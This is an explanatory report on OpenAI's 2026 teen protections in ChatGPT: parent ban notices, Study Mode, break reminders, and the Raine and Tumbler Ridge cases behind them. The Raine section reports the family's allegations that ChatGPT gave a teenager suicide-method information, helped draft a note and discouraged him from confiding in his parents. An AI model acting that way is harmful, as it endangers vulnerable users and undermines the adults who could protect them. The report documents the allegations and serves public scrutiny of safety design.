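# OpenAI's July 2026 teen measures for ChatGPT: telling parents about bans, break reminders, time limits and the case for teen access

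## What did OpenAI announce in July 2026, and what was new?

OpenAI has offered parental controls in ChatGPT since September 2025. They let a parent manage settings on a teenager's account once the two have linked their accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI added to these controls. It announced that it would notify a parent when it bans a teenager from ChatGPT over violence, and it let parents switch on Study Mode, which guides students with questions and steps instead of giving the answer at once. It also said that teenagers would see more frequent on-screen reminders to take a break after long use.

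OpenAI announced the changes in two documents. One was a note dated 13 July, added to the top of the web page that had introduced parental controls the year before. In the note, which appears in English on the Swedish edition of that page, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), OpenAI said it was widening its alerts to cover more situations in which a teen may urgently need an adult. Its only example was a ban for violent activity. OpenAI does not intend fiction, games, talk about news or politics, general anger or abstract questions to trigger these alerts. The rest of the note announced the Study Mode switch and did not mention break reminders or time limits.

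Three days later OpenAI published a longer post, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). Much of it is an argument for letting teenagers use AI before they are adults, provided that companies build in protections for their age. The company repeated the two measures of 13 July and added the more frequent break reminders. It also described many features it had already built, so it is hard to tell from the post what changed that week. For example, the existing quiet hours, which are scheduled times when a teen cannot use ChatGPT, appear in the same passage as the new message about bans.

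OpenAI described what triggers the ban notice slightly differently each time. On 13 July it was "violent activity", and on 16 July it was a breach of the usage policies on violent threats or acts of violence online. OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood at the start of August, has the most exact wording, a ban "for conversations relating to acts of violence". That ties the notice to the teenager's own exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI uses both "banned" and "deactivated" for the same act.

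### Linked accounts and what a parent can see

The minimum age for ChatGPT is 13, and according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*, parents had no way to control how their children used it before parental controls launched in September 2025. OpenAI also runs age prediction, a model that uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18, so that ChatGPT can apply teen protections automatically. Age prediction does not connect teenagers to their parents, so even if the model identifies a teenager correctly, no adult would receive a ban notice unless the family has linked accounts.

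Under OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent or guardian can invite a teen to link accounts, or the teen can invite them, by text message or email. Once the other side accepts, the parent can manage the teen's settings from their own account. A parent can link to several children's accounts, but a teen can link to only one adult at a time, so in a two-parent household only one parent gets OpenAI's messages directly.

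Either side can end the link at any time. If the teen ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer change the settings or receive alerts about the account. The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. The company then notifies both people, removes the parental controls and stops the alerts. This identification can be wrong, so OpenAI lets a user who left the teen experience too soon go through age verification. Verification does not restore the link, so the parent has to send a new invitation and the teen has to accept it.

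A linked parent can see the settings and, in limited situations, gets a safety notification, OpenAI's term for a message about a serious concern. The notification briefly describes the kind of concern and any action OpenAI has taken on the account. The parent cannot read conversations, browse the chat history or watch activity as it happens, and OpenAI's support staff cannot give parents a transcript. The teen can see which settings are on but cannot change the ones the parent manages.

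In September 2025 those settings covered the following:

- extra filtering of sensitive content, which comes on automatically when the accounts link and which the parent may turn off;
- quiet hours;
- voice mode, image generation and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from one chat to the next), each of which the parent can turn off;
- whether OpenAI may use the teen's conversations to improve its models.

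By the start of August 2026, OpenAI had added the Study Mode setting and two switches for ChatGPT Work, a part of the product that can run code and visit websites. Most features are on unless a parent turns them off, but quiet hours and Study Mode are off by default. At the start of August, OpenAI's help pages listed the use of a linked teen's conversations to improve its models as off by default. By late October, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed that setting as on by default.

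### What changed in July

| Measure | Before July 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban notice to a linked parent | Did not exist | New |
| Study Mode | Teens could turn it on themselves | New: a linked parent can make it the default for new chats |
| Break reminders for teens | Less frequent | New: more frequent, at an interval OpenAI did not give |
| Quiet hours | Available since September 2025 | No change announced |
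| Switches for voice and images | Available since September 2025 | No change announced |
| Self-harm alerts to a linked parent | Available since September 2025 | No change announced |

The ban notice is the largest of the three changes. As recently as April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* described only one occasion for contacting a parent. This was when the company's systems and trained reviewers found possible signs of acute distress in a teen, which in practice meant self-harm. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* described the new notice as letting parents know that their child might be a danger to others, and linked it to criticism of OpenAI over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, whose suspect had used ChatGPT. A ban notice tells parents of both a concern and a step OpenAI has already taken against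 the account, whereas a self-harm alert rests on a reviewer's judgement of how the teenager is doing.

A parent with a linked account can now make Study Mode the default for a teenager's new chats. Teenagers could already choose the mode themselves, and they still can. The parent's setting covers the main ChatGPT experience but not GPTs, which are customised versions of the chatbot, or Projects, which keep related chats together. Some changes to settings also apply only to conversations started afterwards.

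The change to break reminders is the hardest to assess. OpenAI wrote that teens who spend extended time in ChatGPT would now get them more often, which implies that some reminders existed before. The company did not say how long "extended" is, how often the reminders had appeared or how often they would appear now. They are not among the settings that parents can manage, so parents cannot change how often they appear or turn them off. But OpenAI announced the reminders for teens in general, whereas the other two measures depend on a linked account.

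The "time limits" in some accounts of ChatGPT's parental controls are quiet hours, which were not new in July. TechRadar wrote of time limits when the controls launched in September 2025, and Engadget's July report listed scheduled hours among the previous year's features. OpenAI's post described quiet hours as something it had already built. None of the July documents describes a separate feature for limiting time.

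The loose wording matters because quiet hours and time limits are different controls. With quiet hours, a parent picks a start time and an end time, and the teenager's linked account does not work between them. A time limit usually means an allowance, such as one hour a day, after which the app stops. A teenager whose quiet hours run from ten at night to seven in the morning can still use ChatGPT for the other fifteen hours. At the start of August a parent could set only one period of quiet hours. By late October OpenAI allowed several, so a family could block both the school day and the night, but its help page still listed no daily allowance.

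The July post also reported two smaller changes related to learning. OpenAI had recently given teens starter prompts for schoolwork, such as turning notes into a study guide or making flashcards, and had extended its interactive mathematics and science material to more than 250 new topics. The post did not date either change to the week of the announcement.

### From August to December 2026

A month after the July post, OpenAI grouped its protections for teenagers under one name. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reported that its global rollout began the same day, 18 August. OpenAI places users in this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if age prediction estimates that they are under 18. Its protections, including stricter handling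 of self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, therefore apply whether or not a parent is involved. Quiet hours and safety notifications still require a linked account.

Much of what was new in August concerned schoolwork. When a teen appears to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment, ChatGPT can now show a homework reminder and steer them towards Study Mode. Teens or parents can also schedule study hours, during which new chats open in Study Mode. Unlike quiet hours, study hours don't block access to ChatGPT.

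OpenAI also tightened the rules for how ChatGPT behaves towards minors. It should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI kept the break reminders, again without saying how often they appear, and added a prompt that warns teens before they upload private or sensitive images.

The main dates after July run as follows:

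- 18 August: OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and says it is adding alerts to linked parents about eating disorders. By late October these are on its help page, with the condition that trained reviewers must first identify behaviour that could signal a health concern. They cover ordinary chats only and leave out ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.
- 7 October: Common Sense Media, a family advocacy group that had advised OpenAI on the 2025 controls, publishes a test of the new product through its research arm. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT gets the rating "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.
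- 30 October: OpenAI announces further measures on violence in a post that appears in the news list OpenAI's *Safety* as "Community safety report and new protections for teens". As Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported, ChatGPT will stop giving teens practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless. For users of any age it will be able to end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. The company says it is working on alerts to parents about these pauses.
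- 1 December: the alerts have begun to reach linked parents, though not yet all of them. In the current edition of OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company describes notices about ended chats and temporary suspensions as "gradually rolling out". Where it had written in October that an account was "deactivated" for violence, it now writes "permanently closed", which separates a ban from the new, temporary suspension.

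## Why did OpenAI start alerting parents, first about self-harm and then about violence?

OpenAI introduced its first alerts to parents, about self-harm, in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. It extended the alerts to bans for violence in July 2026, five months after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

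The two cases differ in most respects, but in both, OpenAI's automated monitoring had picked up the conversations well before anyone died, according to the family in the first case and OpenAI itself in the second. At the time, the company had no system for alerting parents to such concerns.

### Adam Raine and the self-harm alerts

Adam Raine lived with his parents and siblings in southern California. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by November he was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his phone afterwards and found the conversations. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco County Superior Court for wrongful death, negligence and product liability, citing the chat logs as evidence.

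The Raines say ChatGPT's replies were encouraging at first. They allege that from January 2025 it gave Adam information about suicide methods, and that it later helped him draft a note. They accept that it repeatedly advised him to seek help, but allege that it also discouraged him several times from confiding in his parents. They say he never told them he was suicidal. If that is right, OpenAI had evidence of the danger that his family lacked.

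*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC, says that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that no meaningful intervention followed. It describes a system that scores messages for how likely they are to concern self-harm. The Raines also allege that OpenAI loosened its protections before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, by dropping a rule that ChatGPT end conversations about suicide and by instructing the model to assume users meant well.

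OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. The company argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and had looked for information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people close to him and been ignored. OpenAI added that using ChatGPT for self-harm broke its terms of service, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

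That last figure supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT often responded as intended, but it also suggests that the software could detect clear signs of danger over a long period while OpenAI had no way to alert an adult.

The case is still open. Edelson PC (2026) wrote in May that courts were still working through threshold legal questions in the lawsuits over AI chatbots, so both accounts of Adam's death are still only the parties' claims.

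OpenAI changed its product much faster than the case moved. On the day the Raines sued, it announced that its newer model, GPT-5, would offer crisis resources more readily and that it planned to let parents oversee their children's use. Parental controls followed in September 2025. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) recounted that they included notifications to parents when the system detected "a moment of acute distress". Pressure also came from others. That September, the Raines testified before Congress alongside Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide in 2024 after forming an attachment to a chatbot on another service, Character.AI.

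Adam's situation is close to the one the self-harm alerts are meant for. He was 16 and living at home with parents who, by their account, did not know. If the alerts had existed that spring, one could have reached a parent, provided Adam had agreed to link his account to theirs and OpenAI's reviewers had judged his messages serious enough. But the alerts did not cover teenagers who seemed dangerous to other people.

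### Tumbler Ridge: a ban, and no call to the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people. She then went to her former secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. More than two dozen others needed treatment for injuries. Engadget's July 2026 article on the ban notices mistakenly dates the shooting to 2025, the year OpenAI banned her account.

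OpenAI confirmed the ban within two weeks of the attack. It also confirmed that staff had considered referring the account to law enforcement, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy, company* (2026) reported. Much of what the public first learned about that discussion came from the Wall Street Journal. According to a summary by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, the newspaper found that the shooter had written about scenarios of gun violence, that OpenAI's automatic review system had flagged the posts in June 2025, and that employees had been concerned enough to consider alerting the authorities. The Journal reported that about a dozen employees were involved.

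OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 26 February in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers found that the account broke OpenAI's usage policies and shut it down. They did not refer it to the police because, on what they could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

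Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her in June 2025, and she turned 18 on 4 August. News reports, such as CTV News' *Here’s what we know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter*, usually give her age as 18, which was her age at the time of the attack.

After the ban, the shooter created a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian*. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, O'Leary wrote, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to answer questions about the second account, and the reason for the late discovery remains unclear.

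The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely wounded, disputes that OpenAI's action was a ban. In their lawsuit, they call it a one-off deactivation that was easy to get around, and allege that OpenAI's own published guidance explained how to register again. This matters for the notices OpenAI now sends, because a parent who learns of a ban could reasonably assume that the teenager no longer has ChatGPT. If the teenager opens a new account, it starts out with no link to the parent, so a second ban would produce no notice.

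### The new threshold and the apology

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had changed its criteria for going to the police several months earlier, with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Under the new criteria, reviewers may find a potential risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered that account today.

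This is a considerable concession, since it means that OpenAI would now report the same conversations to the police. The company changed its criteria at some point between the ban and the letter, apparently before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention whether anyone had applied the new criteria to earlier bans. If OpenAI had done so in time, by its own reckoning it would have referred this account to the police.

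In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up a direct contact point for Canadian police, improve its detection of people who return after a ban, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. It also promised to point users in distress to help near where they live. O'Leary did not propose telling parents. Two months later, on 28 April, OpenAI still described most bans for violence as a matter between the company and the user.

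Altman apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting law enforcement when OpenAI first flagged the account. Within a week, the victims' families filed their first lawsuits in the United States.

By the summer governments were also taking action. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over risks to minors, complaining among other things that ChatGPT had "no parental oversight", according to ABC11. On 7 July British Columbia said it might sue too, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. may 'use the courts' to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported. OpenAI announced the ban notices six days later. This timing fits Engadget's account, which tied the notices to criticism over Tumbler Ridge, but it is weaker evidence for any single cause. OpenAI is unlikely to have designed and built the feature in those six days.

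Alerting parents also gave OpenAI a way to respond to cases that fall short of its threshold for calling the police. In June 2025 its reviewers could either ban the user or ban her and call the police. For a teenager with a linked account, they can now also alert a parent. Lowering the threshold for calling the police has drawbacks of its own. Cheng and Jones quoted Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, who warned against making AI companies "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". Khoo argued that the resulting invasions of privacy would most affect groups that are already marginalised.

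### What the families and the province allege

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge came in four rounds:

- **March 2026.** Maya Gebala's parents sued in the British Columbia Supreme Court. Fortune (2026) reported their claim that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event.
- **29 April 2026.** Families of seven victims, among them Maya Gebala's, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death, product liability and aiding and abetting.
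- **2 September 2026.** Thirty people who were at the school during the attack, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar suits in the same court.
- **21 September 2026.** The province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman there too.

All the American suits centre on the decision of June 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, in the April complaints, the families allege that a safety team reviewed the conversations and urged management to notify the authorities, but the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. The families also allege that the team judged the conversations to be a credible threat of gun violence against real people. If true, this contradicts O'Leary's account that reviewers looked for a credible and imminent plan and did not find one.

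The September plaintiffs went further, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team. They make the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but cannot yet show it from direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the allegation was "absolutely false". Kwon said that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators report to Kwon himself. He also denied that OpenAI considers politics or public relations in such decisions. Internal records could show who made the decision and on whose advice.

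British Columbia's case rests on similar allegations, drawn from the Wall Street Journal's reporting and from whistleblowers. The province's central assertion is that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). The RCMP, or Royal Canadian Mounted Police, polices Tumbler Ridge. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province wants damages for its recovery costs, including replacing the school, and a court order making OpenAI change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to working with governments and the police and to continuing its safety work.

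OpenAI also argues that a Californian court is the wrong place for the victims' suits. In a motion summarised in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company told the judge that the witnesses and much of the evidence about causes are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena. The witnesses it listed include police officers, mental health providers and school officials, which suggests that it will ask what other institutions knew and did. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has defended suing in California, arguing that OpenAI made the alleged decision at its headquarters there.

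Relations between OpenAI and British Columbia had worsened by then. Premier David Eby blamed the thirty new lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026). Later in September, Mother Jones described the shooter's alleged conversations with ChatGPT, and Sharma said the details shocked her, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

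### Would a ban notice have reached a parent in this case?

As events unfolded, no notice could have gone out. The dates alone rule it out.

| Date | Event | Shooter's age |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the first account | 17 |
| 4 August 2025 | The shooter's birthday | 18 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, including linked accounts | 18 |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting | 18 |
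| July 2026 | OpenAI introduces ban notices | – |

Whether today's system would have sent a useful alert in June 2025 depends on the user's age, whether their account was linked to a parent's, and whether that parent could have acted on it.

Van Rootselaar only just met the age condition, as she was under 18 when OpenAI banned her first account. O'Leary's letter does not include the age she had given OpenAI. Even under an improved system, the ban on her second account might not have led to an alert. Links end at 18, so if OpenAI had identified her as an adult when it caught and banned that account after early August, it would not have told a parent. For the last six months before the attack, only a referral to the police could have carried a warning outside the company.

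It is unknown whether she would have had a linked account. Nobody could link accounts in June 2025, so her case offers no direct evidence. She would have had to agree to a link and leave it in place. The linked parent would probably have been her mother, whom she lived with, since her father has described himself as estranged from her.

If the mother had received a notice, she would have learned of the ban and the general reason for it. She already had reason to worry. Police had come to the home several times over her child's mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and Van Rootselaar had been hospitalized under the province's Mental Health Act. Those visits concerned mental illness and self-harm, so she might have learned something new from a notice about violence. She could have passed it on to doctors or to the police, who already knew the family.

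She might also have done something about the guns. On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar took two guns from the home (The New York Times, 2026). According to court filings in a related criminal case, she got guns out of the family safe, so locking them up had not been enough. Police had removed firearms from the home within the previous two years, then returned them to their lawful owner. Accounts differ on whether any of those were used in the attack. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized either the main weapon or the shotgun found at the home, but according to a court filing reported in November, it had returned a gun later used in the shooting.

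The timing also weakens the case for the notice, because nearly eight months passed between the ban and the attack. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man in Washington State with conspiracy, alleging that he and Van Rootselaar had discussed preparations in private messages on Discord, a chat service, from November 2025. If those messages mark the start of the plan, a notice in June 2025 would have reached her mother months before there was a plan to discover. The families dispute that timeline, alleging that OpenAI's system had flagged the account in June for "gun violence activity and planning".

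Finally, the parent who would have received the notice was among the first people the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed. In a similar case, a Massachusetts district attorney charged a 17-year-old in August 2026 with murdering his mother and brother. The prosecutor said he had earlier talked to ChatGPT about fantasies of killing his family, ABC11 reported. In such a household, a ban notice could warn a parent who is also a potential victim, although the brief message OpenAI describes might not tell her that she is in danger herself.

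## How does a ban for violence lead to a message to a parent?

OpenAI's software first flags a conversation. If the company judges that the conversation breaks its rules on violence and bans the account, a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's at the time receives a short message. It gives the general reason for the ban but includes none of the teenager's words. OpenAI decides separately whether to contact the police, and its published criteria for doing so don't involve parents.

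### From a flagged conversation to a ban

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the early steps in April 2026, three months before it introduced ban notices. Automated systems scan users' prompts, uploaded files and behavior, as well as ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The systems combine classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories, such as threats), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. The company also accepts reports from people.

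OpenAI typically responds to flagged content by warning the user or blocking ChatGPT from answering, and it may stop the user from sharing the chat. It reserves bans for "egregious behavior" in a very limited set of circumstances. If a teenager asks one alarming question and ChatGPT refuses to answer, a parent will therefore probably not hear about it.

According to the April account, trained staff review the accounts and conversations that the software flags. They read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review, or find that the user has broken the usage policies or may carry out an act of violence.

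OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using the company's services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". Another clause covers developing, obtaining or using weapons. This version took effect on 20 November. OpenAI's earlier *Usage policies* (2025), which applied when ban notices began in July, had the same wording on all three points. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clarified protections for children and teenagers among the changes, but nothing on threats or violence in general.

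These clauses list kinds of conduct but set no threshold. A teenager who writes that a classmate deserves to be hurt may be venting or making a threat, and whoever reviews the case has to judge which. OpenAI has not said how serious a conversation must be before it bans a teenager.

When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones, an effort that failed in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI explained on a help page in November that for some offences it sends a warning first and closes the account only if the problem continues. A warning alone does not trigger a ban notice, so a linked parent may not know that the teenager has already been warned.

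### What the notices are not meant to cover

On 13 July, OpenAI listed the exclusions as fictional writing, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger and abstract questions. The list is not in OpenAI's usage policies, and it was not on the parental controls help page in August or late October.

The notice to a parent follows from a ban, so the exclusions could work in two ways. OpenAI might not ban teenagers over the excluded content, or it might ban them without telling the parent. The first is more likely, because the company said in April that it wanted to allow neutral questions about violence for factual, historical or educational reasons, and it has not described any check between a ban and a notice that could stop the notice. If so, the exclusions would not prevent a notice when OpenAI bans a teenager by mistake.

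They are also harder to apply to mixed cases. A teenager might discuss a video game and then threaten another player by name, or ask an abstract question about school security soon after describing a grudge. Reviewers who can see the surrounding conversation have a fair chance of telling these apart. Software that reacts to a single message has less information, so it matters whether a person reviews every ban.

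### Does a person review every ban?

OpenAI's account of this process became less definite during the autumn. At the start of August, OpenAI described a single process for self-harm and violence. Its systems detected worrying prompts, which "a small team of specially trained reviewers" then evaluated. The team looked for signs of acute distress in self-harm cases and considered whether conversations about violence "may require account action". The linked parent then received a notification.

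By late October, OpenAI had rewritten this part of the page. Specially trained reviewers still assessed concerns about self-harm, and now also disordered eating, before OpenAI sent any notification. The new text had only one sentence on violence: "Review processes for account deactivations may differ."

OpenAI did not explain the change, and there are at least three ways to read it:

- The company may have corrected its description. Bans could be the work of the staff who enforce the rules for users of all ages, while the specialist team deals with teenagers in distress.
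- It may ban some accounts automatically, with no person involved unless the user appeals.
- People may review the ban, while the notice then goes out automatically.

The April account describes trained staff assessing flagged accounts in context, which favours the first reading. But it predates the ban notices, and the October wording fits all three readings.

The difference matters most when OpenAI makes a mistake. In September 2025 the company accepted that its self-harm alerts would sometimes be false alarms, and argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. A mistaken self-harm alert leads to an anxious conversation with a child who turns out to be fine, but a mistaken ban notice is harder to undo because the parent learns that OpenAI has already judged the teenager's conduct and acted on it.

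### What the parent receives

Safety notifications are on by default once two accounts are linked, but OpenAI may not be able to send any for a few hours. They arrive by email, text message or push notification, depending on the parent's contact details and preferences.

OpenAI published a sample ban notice in July. As Engadget described it, the parent first sees an alert about an "important update" to the child's account. If they choose "Learn More", they can read in a longer message that OpenAI has deactivated the account for breaking its policies on acts of violence. A parent who ignores the first alert as routine account mail could miss the reason.

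According to OpenAI, the longer message includes the type of concern and the deactivation, and may include support resources or a way to contact OpenAI Support, but it contains no transcript. OpenAI also does not list the name of anyone the teenager threatened, any weapon or date the teenager mentioned, or whether the company has contacted the police. A parent who reads "acts of violence" therefore cannot tell from the message whether it refers to a detailed plan or a single threat made in anger.

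OpenAI's advice to parents on what to do next fits self-harm better than violence. In August the company promised links to support resources only with self-harm notifications. By October it had dropped that restriction, but it still advised parents to ask about the teen's immediate safety, listen without judgement and help the teen reach a trusted person, a professional or a crisis helpline. It told them to call emergency services if the teen might harm themselves or faced an immediate threat. The only advice that covered anyone the teen might hurt was a general line about contacting emergency services when "someone" may be in immediate danger.

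OpenAI consulted several experts when designing these features. The only one it named in connection with violence was Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent violence online. Moonshot's founder and chief executive, Vidhya Ramalingam, endorsed the notices in OpenAI's July post. She called notifying a parent, "with a route to more context", a critical first step, and said many other measures would be needed. OpenAI has not said what Moonshot recommended or whether it tested the notices with parents.

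It is unclear what the "route to more context" offers parents. A parent can write to OpenAI Support, but support staff cannot share a transcript, and the company has not said what else they may disclose. The other source is the teenager, who has a reason to play the matter down and has probably lost access to the chats along with the account. The parent may therefore be unable to check the teenager's version of what happened.

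### Appeals

A banned user can appeal through a link in the email about the closure, or through a form if they cannot open that email. OpenAI asks them to explain why they think the closure was a mistake, and warns that a review does not guarantee they will get the account back.

OpenAI gives these instructions to the account holder and has no separate procedure for families. It has not said whether a parent can appeal on a teenager's behalf, or whether it delays the notice until the appeal period ends. It aims to cut off access immediately, which suggests that it does not delay the notice. It has also not said whether it tells the parent when it reverses a ban. If it does not, a parent who was told of the accusation might learn only from the teenager that it was withdrawn.

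### How police referral works alongside the notice

When reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI goes beyond a ban and investigates the case in more depth. Staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company goes to the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" danger to other people, even if the user has not named a target, a means and a time.

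The notice to a parent and the referral to the police are independent of each other. A ban over violence is enough for a notice, even if the danger is remote, but not for a referral. An imminent and credible threat is enough for a referral, whatever the user's age and whether or not a parent has linked an account. A linked teenager's conversations can therefore lead to a notice alone or to both. OpenAI has not said whether it tells the police that it has alerted a parent, or whether it would withhold a notice at their request, for example to avoid warning a suspect.

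In September 2025, when its only alerts concerned self-harm, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, such as when someone's life was in immediate danger and no parent could be reached. The April criteria for threats to other people do not require OpenAI to try to reach the parents first.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI gave its first figure for these referrals in a post on violence prevention, reporting more than 200 between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company did not break the number down by country or type of threat, report arrests or charges, or provide an earlier quarter for comparison. It also did not say how many of the users were teenagers. The figure amounts to more than two referrals a day on average, but without outcomes we cannot tell whether the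 threshold for referral is too high or too low.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that the referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to kill his son, aged eight, and attack the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If his detention began with his arrest, he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was counting.

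The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators in Brazil only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A parent who receives a ban notice gets neither the teen's messages nor ChatGPT's replies.

### The measures of October 2026

In the same post, OpenAI announced measures that apply well before a ban and said they would start to roll out within weeks. Some restrict what ChatGPT will tell people, and others interrupt the user.

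For users of all ages, ChatGPT will give fewer details of past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even when other websites have them. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it will not reconstruct an attack or describe the attacker's weapons or their source, and will avoid detailed comparisons of the harm different attacks caused. People can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to recognise warning signs.

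The new limit on practical information about weapons and security systems applies only to teenagers, who can still use ChatGPT to find support, calm a conflict or contact a trusted adult. ChatGPT will also be more cautious with any information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI is working to apply the same caution to users it predicts are under 18 even when their chats contain no such signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). This approach does not depend on correctly inferring a teenager's intentions, but it also restricts the many who ask out of curiosity or for schoolwork.

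Ended chats and the pauses that may follow them depend on the user's behaviour. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs, and said in the post that it was still working out how to recognise them reliably.

The ban notice introduced in July does not cover a pause, because a pause is only a temporary suspension. Parents learn of a pause only through the separate notices about ended chats and suspensions, which by 1 December had not yet reached every linked parent.

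These newer notices could reach a family sooner than a ban notice, when a teenager is dwelling on violence but has not done anything that merits a ban. They are also likely to be based on weaker evidence. Software ends the chats, and OpenAI did not say in October whether a person looks at them before it pauses an account.

The last measure is a Community Safety Report, which OpenAI will publish every six months. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, almost exactly the first six months of ban notices. OpenAI says it will use the report to explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, and will include anonymised examples and relevant data. As Rijo noted, it has not committed to publishing the number of accounts it bans or chats it ends. It has also not promised to report how many parents it has notified or how many bans it has reversed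 on appeal. It has published neither of those last two figures so far, so people outside the company cannot tell how many ban notices it has sent.

### Four cases

The table applies OpenAI's published procedures, as of early December 2026, to particular teenagers and gives the expected result in each case.

| Case | What the teenager is told | What a parent is told | What the police are told |
|---|---|---|---|
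| A linked teen writes a violent short story | Probably nothing; perhaps a refusal or a warning | Nothing | Nothing |
| A linked teen plans to attack a named classmate | That OpenAI has closed the account, why, and how to appeal | That OpenAI has closed the account over acts of violence | Details of the threat, if OpenAI judges it imminent and credible |
| A teen with no linked account makes the same plan | The same as the linked teen | Nothing | The same as for the linked teen |
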